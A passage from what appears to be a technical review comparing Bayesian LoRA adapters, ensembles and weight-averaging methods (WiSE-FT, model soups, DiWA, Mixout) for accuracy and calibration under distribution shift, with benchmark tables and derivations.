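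But the ensemble's members were probably not equivalent to the single adapter. An ensemble's NLL cannot exceed the mean NLL of its members. Yet on SymbolicRegressionQA with the eight-billion model, the ensemble has an NLL of 0.132 and the single adapter 0.092, a gap about ten times the variation between seeds. The 1.7-billion model's ensemble is also worse on familiar circuits, at 0.325 against 0.294. In these cases the members must have been worse on average than the single adapter, perhaps because they had less effective training. The drop on MMLU could have the same cause. This also makes the finding that BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL often outperform ensembles less certain.

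### From circuits to formulas

In Circuit Logic, the benchmark's test of a new format, models must decide whether a logic circuit's output is true or false. Samplawski and colleagues trained models on 10,000 circuits drawn in text characters and tested them on 1,000 written as formulas, or the reverse. The table gives accuracy on formulas after training on drawn circuits, and its variation between seeds.

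| Weights | LoRA | Ensemble | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 83.1 ± 0.4 | 83.0 ± 0.3 | 82.9 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 78.4 ± 3.8 | 75.8 ± 9.3 | 66.4 ± 4.4 | 71.3 ± 8.4 | 67.1 ± 3.9 |
| 4 billion | 66.0 ± 6.9 | 78.1 ± 8.7 | 80.3 ± 3.4 | 78.4 ± 6.7 | 62.6 ± 3.4 |
| 8 billion | 82.3 ± 1.0 | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 83.0 ± 0.4 | 82.6 ± 0.9 | 76.6 ± 2.5 |

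After the change of format, BLoB scores 12 points below LoRA on the 1.7-billion model and 14 points above it on the 4-billion one, so testing only one of these models would lead to a wrong conclusion. The two methods are nearly equal at the smallest and largest sizes. On familiar circuits, the accuracies at every size are within four points of one another, so the large differences appear only when the format changes.

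TFB does worse than LoRA at all four sizes, by 3 to 11 points. This comparison isolates the effect of sampling unusually well, because TFB only adds noise around a finished LoRA adapter. The noise raised the NLL on familiar circuits by 25% to 40%, so TFB's search seems to have allowed too much noise. Even so, accuracy on those circuits fell by only 1 to 3 points. As in the HMC experiments on digits, random changes to the parameters did more damage on shifted inputs than on familiar ones.

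Training on formulas and testing on circuits is harder. The four-billion-weight model fine-tuned with LoRA scores exactly 61.3 percent with every seed, which suggests that it gives the same answer to all 1,000 circuits and is correct for 613 of them. The untrained model scores 38.7 percent, the exact complement, so it probably gives the opposite answer every time. If so, the benefit of fine-tuning on this dataset is closer to 23 points than to the 45 in the earlier table.

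On the eight-billion-parameter model, BLoB reaches 74.0 percent in this direction, compared with 64.5 for LoRA and 70.5 for ScalaBL. BLoB is slightly less accurate than LoRA on familiar formulas, so the gain is specific to the shift. The ensemble scores only 65.2 percent, which suggests that how BLoB trains the adapter matters more than averaging. Seligmann and colleagues found a similar pattern on Amazon reviews, with a large gain for a variational method and none for an ensemble. At the other three model sizes, BLoB leads LoRA by about one point.

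This direction also shows how temperature scaling can fail. The four-billion-parameter model is slightly underconfident on formulas, so the fitted temperature raises its confidence. On circuits it is already overconfident, and the same temperature raises its NLL from 0.77 to 0.85. BLoB and ScalaBL score 0.68 and 0.67, only slightly better than the 0.69 from answering every question with a probability of 0.5.

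### Noisy medical images

Samplawski and colleagues tested vision-language models on noisy radiology images after training them on 1,681 questions from SLAKE. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the noise had a standard deviation of up to 128, enough to obscure most of the image. Accuracy fell sharply for every method as the noise increased, so averaging did not prevent the drop.

At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA gave wrong answers with low entropy (high confidence). BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy on their wrong answers, but temperature scaling was again competitive. The variational methods kept their advantage over ordinary LoRA at ranks from 4 to 32 and with a different model, Gemma 3.

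Users need to know a model's entropy on right answers as well as wrong ones. If the model becomes equally unsure about both, a doctor can't use its uncertainty to decide which answers to check. Plotting accuracy on the questions that remain after the model declines the uncertain ones would test whether its uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones.

### Small training sets

Uncertainty about an adapter should matter most when there is little data. To test this, Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on nested subsets of Winogrande and tested it on the same 1,267 questions each time. These questions come from the same source as the training data, so the experiment does not test distribution shift.

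| Training questions | Passes through the data | Accuracy: LoRA | BLoB | NLL: LoRA | Temperature-scaled | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 71.7 | 73.9 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 640 | 31 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 85.9 | 85.0 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

BLoB's advantage over LoRA disappears with the largest training set, as one would expect if more data shrinks the posterior. The second column suggests another explanation. Every run lasted 5,000 steps with four questions per step, which means 125 passes through the smallest set and two through the largest. This repetition may cause much of LoRA's very high NLL on the small sets, and stopping training earlier might have removed that excess without using a posterior. As in the other tests, the single-setting baseline is not well regularised.

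Temperature scaling has a different advantage here, because it used a validation set of 30,164 labelled questions, nearly 190 times as many as the smallest training set. Fitting the temperature takes far fewer, but someone with only 160 labelled examples would have to hold some of them back from training.

Bayesian training can also leave small models underfit. With 640 training questions, BLoB on the 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 53.4 percent, barely above guessing, while LoRA scores 59.7 percent. BLoB has a much lower ECE than LoRA (0.038 against 0.381), but its NLL of 0.691 is almost the same as that of a model that always gives both options a probability of 0.5.

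### Choosing which examples to label

The benchmark's strongest case for Bayesian adapters is active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled questions from SymbolicRegressionQA. In each round they trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 randomly chosen unlabelled questions, and added the ten highest-scoring ones to the training set.

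For single-setting methods, the score was the entropy of the prediction. For Bayesian methods, it was the disagreement among the samples' predictions, measured with the entropy measure from the opening section. The difference matters when a question is inherently ambiguous. If every sample gives two options a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is high but the disagreement is zero, and the model would learn little from a label. If half the samples give one option a probability of 1 and the other half give the other option a probability of 1, the entropy of the average prediction is the same but the disagreement is at its maximum.

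All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the single-setting methods, including temperature scaling. ScalaBL did best, and ensembles and TFB also did well. Samplawski and colleagues attribute ScalaBL's result to regularisation from its small random subspace. They suspect that Laplace-LoRA did poorly because such small training sets give a bad estimate of the curvature.

Each method selected its own training questions and also made the final predictions, so a better NLL doesn't necessarily mean that it selected better questions. The improvement could come from the calibration advantage these methods already have on small datasets. Training an ordinary adapter on the questions ScalaBL selected would separate the two effects.

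### Time per prediction

The benchmark's sampling methods all take about the same time, since each runs the network ten times per question. Their peak memory is about the same as for one adapter, because the samples run one after another.

Using fewer samples takes less time. *Bayesian-LoRA* found that its method took 1.5 times as long as LoRA with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four, while BLoB with four samples took 6.3 times as long. Increasing the model's size from 8 to 14 billion weights with ordinary LoRA adds 5.5 points on MMLU, several times more than any Bayesian method adds at a fixed size.

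### Writing and step-by-step reasoning

Averaging is less straightforward when a model writes text, because there are two ways to do it. The Bayesian average applies to the whole text $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,\theta_s).$$

It is easier to average the samples' probabilities at each token and multiply the results than to average their probabilities for whole texts. Suppose one sample gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1. Averaging whole texts gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while averaging token by token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The results differ because averaging whole texts in effect puts more weight on samples that predicted the earlier tokens well, while averaging token by token weights all samples equally throughout.

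*Bayesian-LoRA* includes two tests beyond multiple choice, neither with a deliberate shift. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, ordinary LoRA had a test NLL of 1.75 per token. One sample from the Bayesian adapter scored 1.71 and an average of two scored 1.66, so the gain came about equally from the adapter's training and from averaging. Temperature scaling made the NLL slightly worse, even on the validation data. This baseline is probably faulty, because a temperature chosen to minimise validation NLL should do at least as well on that data as a temperature of 1, which leaves the model unchanged.

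The other test used MATH, a set of competition problems that the model solves by writing out its reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers and the NLL of the reasoning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B: accuracy | NLL | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 49.8 | 2.17 | 61.8 | 1.10 |
| LoRA, temperature-scaled | 49.9 | 1.96 | 61.7 | 1.02 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 49.8 | 0.81 | 61.8 | 0.90 |
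| BLoB | 47.2 | 1.21 | 60.4 | 0.99 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1 | 0.51 | 61.9 | 0.72 |

Accuracy again changes little, and BLoB loses 1.4 to 2.6 points. Calibration improves a great deal, and this time temperature scaling recovers only a small part of the improvement. A single temperature may be too crude for a long solution, in which some tokens are nearly certain and others have several plausible options. If the calibration result holds up, Bayesian adapters would be more useful for reasoning than for multiple choice, but the result comes from one study whose temperature baseline looks doubtful elsewhere.

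*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) uses several models to choose among finished texts. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates a set of candidates and picks the one most similar, on average, to the other texts the model might have written. The paper extends this average to texts from several versions of the model, each with different parameters. It reports that this can improve translation, summarisation and the conversion of data into sentences, including with a LoRA-adapted version of the small language model Gemma-2B. The tests used standard datasets for these tasks, so the gains do not show how well the method works on a new subject or format.

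## Can one averaged set of weights do as well?

Averaging the weights of several models produces one model that needs a single pass per input. On shifted images, such models have often matched ensembles, provided all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. In some recent tests, a model from one well-regularised run has performed almost as well as both.

### When the two averages agree

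To first order, a model with averaged weights predicts the average of its members' predictions, and the error grows with the square of the distance between them. A network with two hidden units shows both the agreement and how it can fail. Let

$$f(x)=\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x),$$

and suppose the network should output $|x|$. The weights $(1,-1)$ do this exactly, and $(1.2,-0.8)$ do it roughly. At $x=2$ the two models output 2 and 2.4, which average to 2.2. The averaged weights, $(1.1,-0.9)$, also output 2.2. The match is exact because each hidden unit is active for the same inputs in both models, so the output is linear in the weights between them.

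The network with weights $(-1,1)$ also outputs $|x|$, with the two hidden units swapped. Averaging the predictions of $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ gives the right answer for every input, but averaging their weights gives $(0,0)$, which always outputs zero. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from one solution to the other, the output is $|1-2\alpha|\,|x|$. The squared error rises from zero to $x^2$ at the midpoint and falls back to zero, so the solutions lie in different basins.

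*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that averaging the weights of an ensemble's members generally gave worse results than a single model, with a larger gap in NLL than in accuracy. Fine-tuning all members from one checkpoint usually avoids this problem because the runs tend to stay in the same loss basin.

### WiSE-FT

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but can lower it on shifted images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of this drop. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift.

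Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ as usual to get $\theta_1$, then moves part of the way back:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

They recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. The table gives accuracy in percent for a large CLIP model. The shifted accuracy is an average over the four ImageNet variants described earlier and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes.

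| Model | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Last layer, WiSE-FT | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| All layers, WiSE-FT | 86.8 | 76.9 |

When only the last layer changes, the class scores are linear in the trained weights, so WiSE-FT is exactly an ensemble of the two models' raw scores. When all layers were fine-tuned, WiSE-FT scored 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model on shifted data. It also added 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam, two WILDS datasets where unadapted CLIP scored below 30 percent.

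WiSE-FT resembles a penalty towards the pretrained weights. Suppose the training loss has curvature $h$ along some direction and its minimum is at $\theta_1$. Adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$ moves the minimum to

$$\theta=\frac{\lambda\,\theta_0+h\,\theta_1}{\lambda+h},$$

which is an interpolation with $\alpha=h/(h+\lambda)$. The MAP estimate thus stays closest to the pretrained weights in directions that the data barely constrain, while WiSE-FT uses the same α in every direction. This makes the penalty look like the more refined method. Yet when Wortsman and colleagues tried the penalty on a smaller CLIP model, varying its strength never matched the best results of WiSE-FT. Only another kind of weight averaging did, a moving average over the course of training. The loss may be far from quadratic over the distances that fine-tuning covers.

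### Model soups

WiSE-FT needs only one fine-tuning run. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged many fine-tuned models instead. They fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, choosing the learning rate, weight decay, training length and data augmentation at random. A "uniform soup" averages the weights of all the runs. A "greedy soup" selects some of them:

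1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out ImageNet training images.
2. Start with the best one.
3. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if held-out accuracy does not fall.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

The greedy soup kept five models. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the same five shifted datasets.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
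| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

On shifted data, both soups roughly match or beat both ensembles. They also score about three points higher than the single run that did best on ImageNet, but that run was not the best on shifted data. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) examined 70 of these models and found one that scored 50.67 percent on shifted data, almost the same as the greedy soup. A single run can therefore do about as well, but someone without labelled shifted data would not know which one to choose, and the soup removes the need to choose.

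With a much larger image model, ViT-G, the greedy soup combined 14 of 58 runs and scored 85.02 percent on shifted data. The run that did best on held-out data scored 84.38 percent on the shifted data, and the greedy ensemble scored 84.33. Even the run with the highest average on the shifted datasets reached only 84.68. On four standard text-classification tasks, without a deliberate shift, greedy soups of BERT or T5 models scored 0 to 1.4 points higher than the best run.

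Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for when two models do better as a soup than as an ensemble. If $\mathcal L$ is the log loss, the ensemble averages raw scores, and α is the second model's share, then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{soup}}-\mathcal L_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}2\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal L_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\operatorname{Var}_Y[\Delta f_Y(x)]\right).$$

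Here $\Delta f_Y$ is the difference between the two models' scores for class $Y$, and β rescales the scores to calibrate the soup. The variance weights each class by the soup's predicted probability. The first term favours the soup if the loss curves upwards along the line between the models, as it does across a basin. The second favours the ensemble, especially when the models disagree about classes that each have substantial probability under the soup. If the scores were linear in the weights, the terms would cancel, because averaging the weights would give the same scores as averaging the models' outputs. The soup has the lower loss when the loss curves upwards more strongly than in that linear case. The approximation tracked the measured differences well, except at the highest learning rate, where the models had moved far from the pretrained weights.

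### DomainBed and DiWA

Studies of new image domains used to choose their training settings in different ways, and some did not report how. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. A model is trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out, and this is repeated for every domain. One way to choose the settings is to hold back a fifth of the images from each training domain and pick the model with the highest accuracy on them. In the original study, which trained 45,900 networks, ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best specialised methods.

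Ramé and colleagues tested DiWA on five DomainBed datasets with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and chose settings using data from the training domains. In the version below, they first trained the final classifier on frozen features, so that every run started from the same weights. They then fine-tuned the whole network 20 times with moderately different settings and averaged the resulting weights. The scores are mean accuracies on held-out domains.

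| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best run on validation data | 65.6 |
| Weights averaged along one run | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.2 |
| DiWA, greedy selection from 20 runs | 67.5 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 68.0 |

DiWA does slightly better than the ensemble and uses a twentieth of the computation at prediction time. However, averaging weights along one run achieves three quarters of the gain from averaging 20 runs. The 60-run version also benefits from using three different splits of the data, so its members together train on images that any one run would hold back for validation.

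To test the role of diversity, Ramé and colleagues trained models on three domains of OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects, and tested them on the fourth, Art. They measured diversity by comparing how often two models made different errors with how often they made errors on the same images. When the models' predictions were more diverse, the averaged weights gained more over the members' mean accuracy. This relationship became steeper when more models were averaged, which the error decomposition predicts. Models from separate runs were more diverse than models from different points in one run, and averaging many of them gave higher accuracy.

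The benefit depended on where the diversity came from. The next table gives accuracy on Art for 20 models. A single ordinary run scored 62.9 percent.

| Starting classifier | Training settings | DiWA | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Moderately varied | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different | Moderately varied | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared | Extremely varied | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Different starting classifiers helped the ensemble but hurt DiWA, so averaging predictions can use some diversity that averaging weights cannot. With 60 models, the ensemble with different starting classifiers reached 68.5 percent accuracy, while the best DiWA version in this comparison reached 67.7. DiWA benefited instead from varying the training objective. Mixing ordinary runs with runs that used Mixup or Coral, a method that aligns features across domains, raised the accuracy of the 20-model weight average to 68.4 percent.

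### Averaging LoRA adapters

Averaging the factors of two LoRA adapters gives

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}2\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}2=\frac14\bigl(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1\bigr).$$

Each adapter's own update has a weight of a quarter instead of a half, and the last two terms combine factors that never trained together. One can get the exact average by stacking the factors:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12B_1&\tfrac12B_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{bmatrix}=\tfrac12\bigl(B_1A_1+B_2A_2\bigr).$$

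*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this construction to combine two runs of an image generator. The stacked adapter can have twice the rank, but it adds no computation at prediction time once merged into the frozen weights. *Latent Merger* (2026) describes an alternative that replaces the exact average with its best approximation at the original rank. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) stacks small nonlinear adapter networks in a similar way, so that one wider adapter computes the average of their outputs.

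Averaging can also shrink the adapter. If $M$ updates have the same length ℓ and each pair has cosine $c$, their average has length

$$\ell\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}}.$$

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which uses adapted models to predict brain scans, reports a cosine similarity of 0.026 between LoRA updates from different seeds. Averaging its 15 updates would produce an update about 30 percent as long as the originals. Yet the adapters computed nearly the same function, and their changes to the predictions had a correlation of 0.93. If the network is close to linear over changes of this size, averaging preserves their shared effect and cancels the rest. Otherwise, the averaged adapter, with its smaller update, may behave more like the unadapted model.

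For language models, Onal and colleagues ran the closest test of an averaged adapter under distribution shift. They used SWA, which averages the weights along one training run. It gained about five points on new question sets but made the NLL much worse.

The centre of a Gaussian posterior is also an average of weights, equal to the average of infinitely many samples. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) compared predictions from this centre with predictions averaged over ten samples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on six sets of common-sense questions, using BLoB and their own method, IVON-LoRA, which learns a Gaussian for both factors. The figures are means over the six sets, with ECE in percent.

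| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| BLoB, centre | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, centre | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

The centre alone achieves almost 90 percent of the reduction in NLL and about 60 percent of the reduction in ECE. Sampling improves calibration further but lowers BLoB's accuracy by 1.7 points. So most of the benefit comes from how these methods train the adapter, though IVON-LoRA also sets the most uncertain tenth of its parameters to zero. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the relative contributions of training and sampling could differ under distribution shift.

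### Stronger single runs

DiWA's single-run baseline used ordinary fine-tuning. In *High-Rate Mixout*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles and DiWA with a more strongly regularised single run. Mixout temporarily resets randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values at each training step. They raised the share of weights reset to 80 or 90 percent and made predictions with one network, using rescaled weights. The table gives accuracy on the same five DomainBed datasets for ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S.

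| Method | Training runs | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| Ensemble | 18 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| DiWA | 18 | 69.0 | 67.1 |
| High-rate Mixout | 1 | 69.1 | 66.3 |

With ResNet-50, Mixout matches the 18-run methods, but mainly because of its result on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. On the other four datasets it averages 71.8 percent, compared with 71.6 for ordinary fine-tuning and 72.3 for DiWA. With ViT-S, it gains a little over half as much as DiWA.

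On OfficeHome, regularising with a squared penalty on distance from the pretrained weights added less than 0.2 points to ordinary fine-tuning, while high-rate Mixout added 1.4 to 1.7. A comparison that uses only the squared penalty may therefore underestimate how well a single setting can perform.

Mixout can also produce an ensemble, because each random selection of weights defines a different subnetwork. On familiar domains, averaging the predictions of about 50 subnetworks matched the single rescaled network. On the unseen Art domain, even 100 subnetworks stayed about one point behind, even though they disagreed more there, on 43 percent of images compared with 28 percent on familiar domains.

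Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a soup from one finished model with MonoSoup, which splits each layer's change from the pretrained weights into strong and weak directions and rescales the two groups. The two scale factors sum to one, so the method always shrinks the change, much like WiSE-FT with two values of α per layer. Starting from the CLIP run that was already best on shifted data, MonoSoup reached 50.9 to 51.6 percent, beating the greedy soup. But a user would more likely start from the run with the best ImageNet accuracy, where it reached only 48.9 to 50.0 percent.

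They also merged every pair of these CLIP models with Model Stock, which averages two updates and shrinks the result when the updates point in different directions. Many merged models did worse than the better member on both ImageNet and shifted data, and the successful pairs tended to have similar updates. Wortsman and colleagues found the opposite trend in the original soup study, with larger gains when the updates were closer to perpendicular. However, they used a different merging rule and compared each average with its members' mean accuracy, which is easier to beat than the better member's.

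Regularisation and weight averaging can also work together. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that its single fine-tuned CLIP model scored 63.2 percent on shifted data, and that interpolating it with the pretrained weights raised the score only to 63.5. FLYP, a rival fine-tuning method, scored 62.3 even after the same interpolation.

Ordinary ensembles of adapters can be a weak alternative. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested five LoRA adapters for a medical image-text model on chest X-rays from another site. The adapters differed only in seed, but their accuracy ranged from 52 to 92 percent. Averaging their predictions gave 72.6 percent, less than the unadapted model's 78.7. On familiar data, the ensemble scored 85.7 percent, below its best member. A single adapter scored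 91.4 percent on the new site, but accuracy varied so much between seeds that another run might have done far worse.

### One setting from several runs

Soups and DiWA train many sets of weights but use a single averaged set for prediction. Their results support the idea that diverse training runs can improve accuracy under shift, but not the idea that a model needs a posterior at test time. Both methods shift the extra computation from prediction to training. DiWA needs 20 or more fine-tuning runs, though a developer may already have most of them from searching for good training settings.

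The runs are also not samples from one posterior. They use different weight decay, which corresponds to different priors, and the greedy version selects them by validation accuracy. If they were samples from a Gaussian posterior, averaging enough of them would recover its centre, which is the MAP estimate. A successful soup is therefore compatible with the view that one good set of weights is enough and that averaging is a reliable way to find it.

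### Losing disagreement as a warning

A model with averaged weights gives one prediction per input, so a user can no longer check whether the original models agreed. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that an ensemble's entropy is the average entropy of its members' predictions plus the disagreement between them. The averaged model's prediction also has an entropy, but a user can't split that entropy into these two parts.

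Disagreement between ensemble members does rise under distribution shift. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 had a disagreement of 0.037 on ordinary test images and 0.176 on the most heavily corrupted ones. But the uncertainty within individual members rose by almost as large a factor, from about 0.10 to 0.42, so a single model's entropy can also give some warning of shift. Disagreement is most useful for telling ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, as in the active-learning experiment.

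Soups also improve calibration much less than ensembles do. Wortsman and colleagues compared a soup and an ensemble of the same 20 models, which differed only in their seeds, and found that only the ensemble substantially improved calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models remain better calibrated under shift than single models, even after the same confidence correction is applied to each. A developer who keeps the original models can still measure their disagreement, but this again takes one pass per model.

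## Is diversity the cause of the gains?

An average of several adapted models can beat a single model for four reasons. The models may make different errors, which partly cancel. The prior, or the noise that a Bayesian method adds during training, may produce a better adapter before any averaging. The gain may come from the extra computation that several models use, in which case a single larger model might use it just as well. Finally, researchers may have tuned the new method more carefully than its baseline. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods with thorough tuning, found that plain LoRA often matched its successors, and concluded that poorly chosen learning rates had given a false impression of progress.

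### Effective robustness

Networks that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on shifted data too. Effective robustness is the shifted accuracy that this trend does not predict:

$$\text{ER}(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\bigr),$$

where β is a trend line fitted to many ordinary single models. Suppose a single network that scores 80 percent on familiar data usually scores 60 on shifted data, and each extra point on the first brings 0.9 points on the second. An ensemble that scores 84 and 63.6 has gained 3.6 points under shift, but its effective robustness is zero. If it scored 66 on the shifted data, its effective robustness would be 2.4 points.

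In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) applied this measure to ensembles. They found the trend for single models from 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. They then trained ten kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and averaged the predictions of four runs at a time. The shifted test sets included newly collected photographs and artificially corrupted ones.

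The ensembles fell on the same lines as the single networks. Every fitted line had a correlation above 0.84, and the coefficients for ensembles and single networks differed by at most 1 percent. The result was the same for NLL. ECE on familiar data hardly predicted ECE on shifted data, so the test was unusable for ECE. Ensembles of different architectures and Monte Carlo dropout showed no effective robustness either.

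This measure also changes how to interpret a gain that is larger on shifted data than on familiar data. If the trend line has a slope greater than one, an ordinary improvement in a single model produces the same pattern. Doan and colleagues' average of five CLIP models gained far more on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones, but without a trend line for single fine-tuned CLIP models, we cannot tell whether a better single model would have gained as much.

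### Why a larger network can match an ensemble

Diversity does explain why an ensemble beats its own members. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and for an averaged prediction it obeys an exact identity:

$$\text{Brier of the average}=\text{mean Brier of the members}-\text{variance of their predictions}.$$

The results of the 2022 study contradict a stronger claim, that diversity gives a protection against shift that no single network can have.

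A larger network can match an ensemble because both reduce variance. Averaging cancels the part of a prediction that depends on the random seed. Theoretical work suggests that enlarging a network that can already fit its training data also makes its predictions depend less on the seed. Abe and colleagues compared four averaged ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. Some correlation is inevitable because both gains are measured from the same starting score, but the observed correlation was about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal performance.

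The same study found that ensemble members disagree more on shifted images mainly because each member is less certain about them. When members were equally uncertain about familiar and shifted images, they disagreed nearly as much on both. In a separate test, however, exact Bayesian inference gave more variance on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even at equal uncertainty. The finding therefore applies to ordinary ensembles and may not hold for an accurate posterior.

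### When more diversity makes an ensemble worse

In a second study, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, changed diversity directly by training 574 ensembles with four different diversity terms. One of their objectives was

$$\ell(\bar f)+(1+\gamma)\Bigl[\frac1M\sum_m\ell(f_m)-\ell(\bar f)\Bigr],$$

where $\ell(\bar f)$ is the loss of the averaged prediction and the bracket is the gap from Jensen's inequality. With $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary training of separate networks. A negative γ makes disagreement cheaper, and a positive γ discourages it.

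Encouraging diversity improved 73 percent of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it harmed 61 percent of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29 percent. On ImageNet, encouraging diversity lowered accuracy from 71.5 percent with ordinary training to 71.1 percent at $\gamma=-0.5$ and 70.2 percent at $\gamma=-0.9$. Discouraging diversity maintained or improved the performance of 74 percent of the large-network ensembles. Accuracy on newly collected CIFAR-10 images followed the same pattern.

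Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to predictions that were already confident and correct. If four networks each give the right class a probability of 0.98, they can disagree only if at least one changes its prediction. Lowering one to 0.5 reduces the average to 0.86 and raises its NLL from 0.02 to 0.15. Training cannot confine the disagreement to test images the ensemble will get wrong, because those are not known in advance. Small networks make fewer confident, correct predictions, so disagreement can do them less harm. Large networks trained to predict numbers could benefit from more diversity. Label smoothing, which reduces confidence, made classifiers less vulnerable to the harm.

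They also built more than a thousand ensembles from a pool of 304 independently trained networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those with mixed architectures did slightly better. But the best ensembles, on both familiar and shifted data, had the most accurate members and very little diversity.

### How far this applies to adapters

Most of the networks in both studies were trained from scratch on the task, so the results apply only partly to adapters. But an adapted foundation model is large and often very confident after fine-tuning, so forcing its samples apart could do the same damage. Similarly, when Sadrtdinov and colleagues moved fine-tuned networks far from their checkpoint, the ensemble became more diverse but less accurate.

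However, the explanation depends on most predictions being correct. A language model that answers 40 percent of exam questions correctly has far fewer correct predictions that could be made wrong. Bayesian training also lowers confidence, which may protect the model as label smoothing does.

Effective robustness is harder to measure after fine-tuning, because one trend line may not fit all the models. Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP models could have similar accuracy on ImageNet and still differ widely in accuracy under distribution shift. A fair trend line would have to be fitted to single models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint with many different settings. The comparison with a "larger single model" also changes for adapters. Raising the rank of a LoRA adapter does not add pretrained knowledge, so the natural alternative to ten samples is one adapter on a larger checkpoint,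 which someone must already have pretrained.

### IBDR and its diversity term

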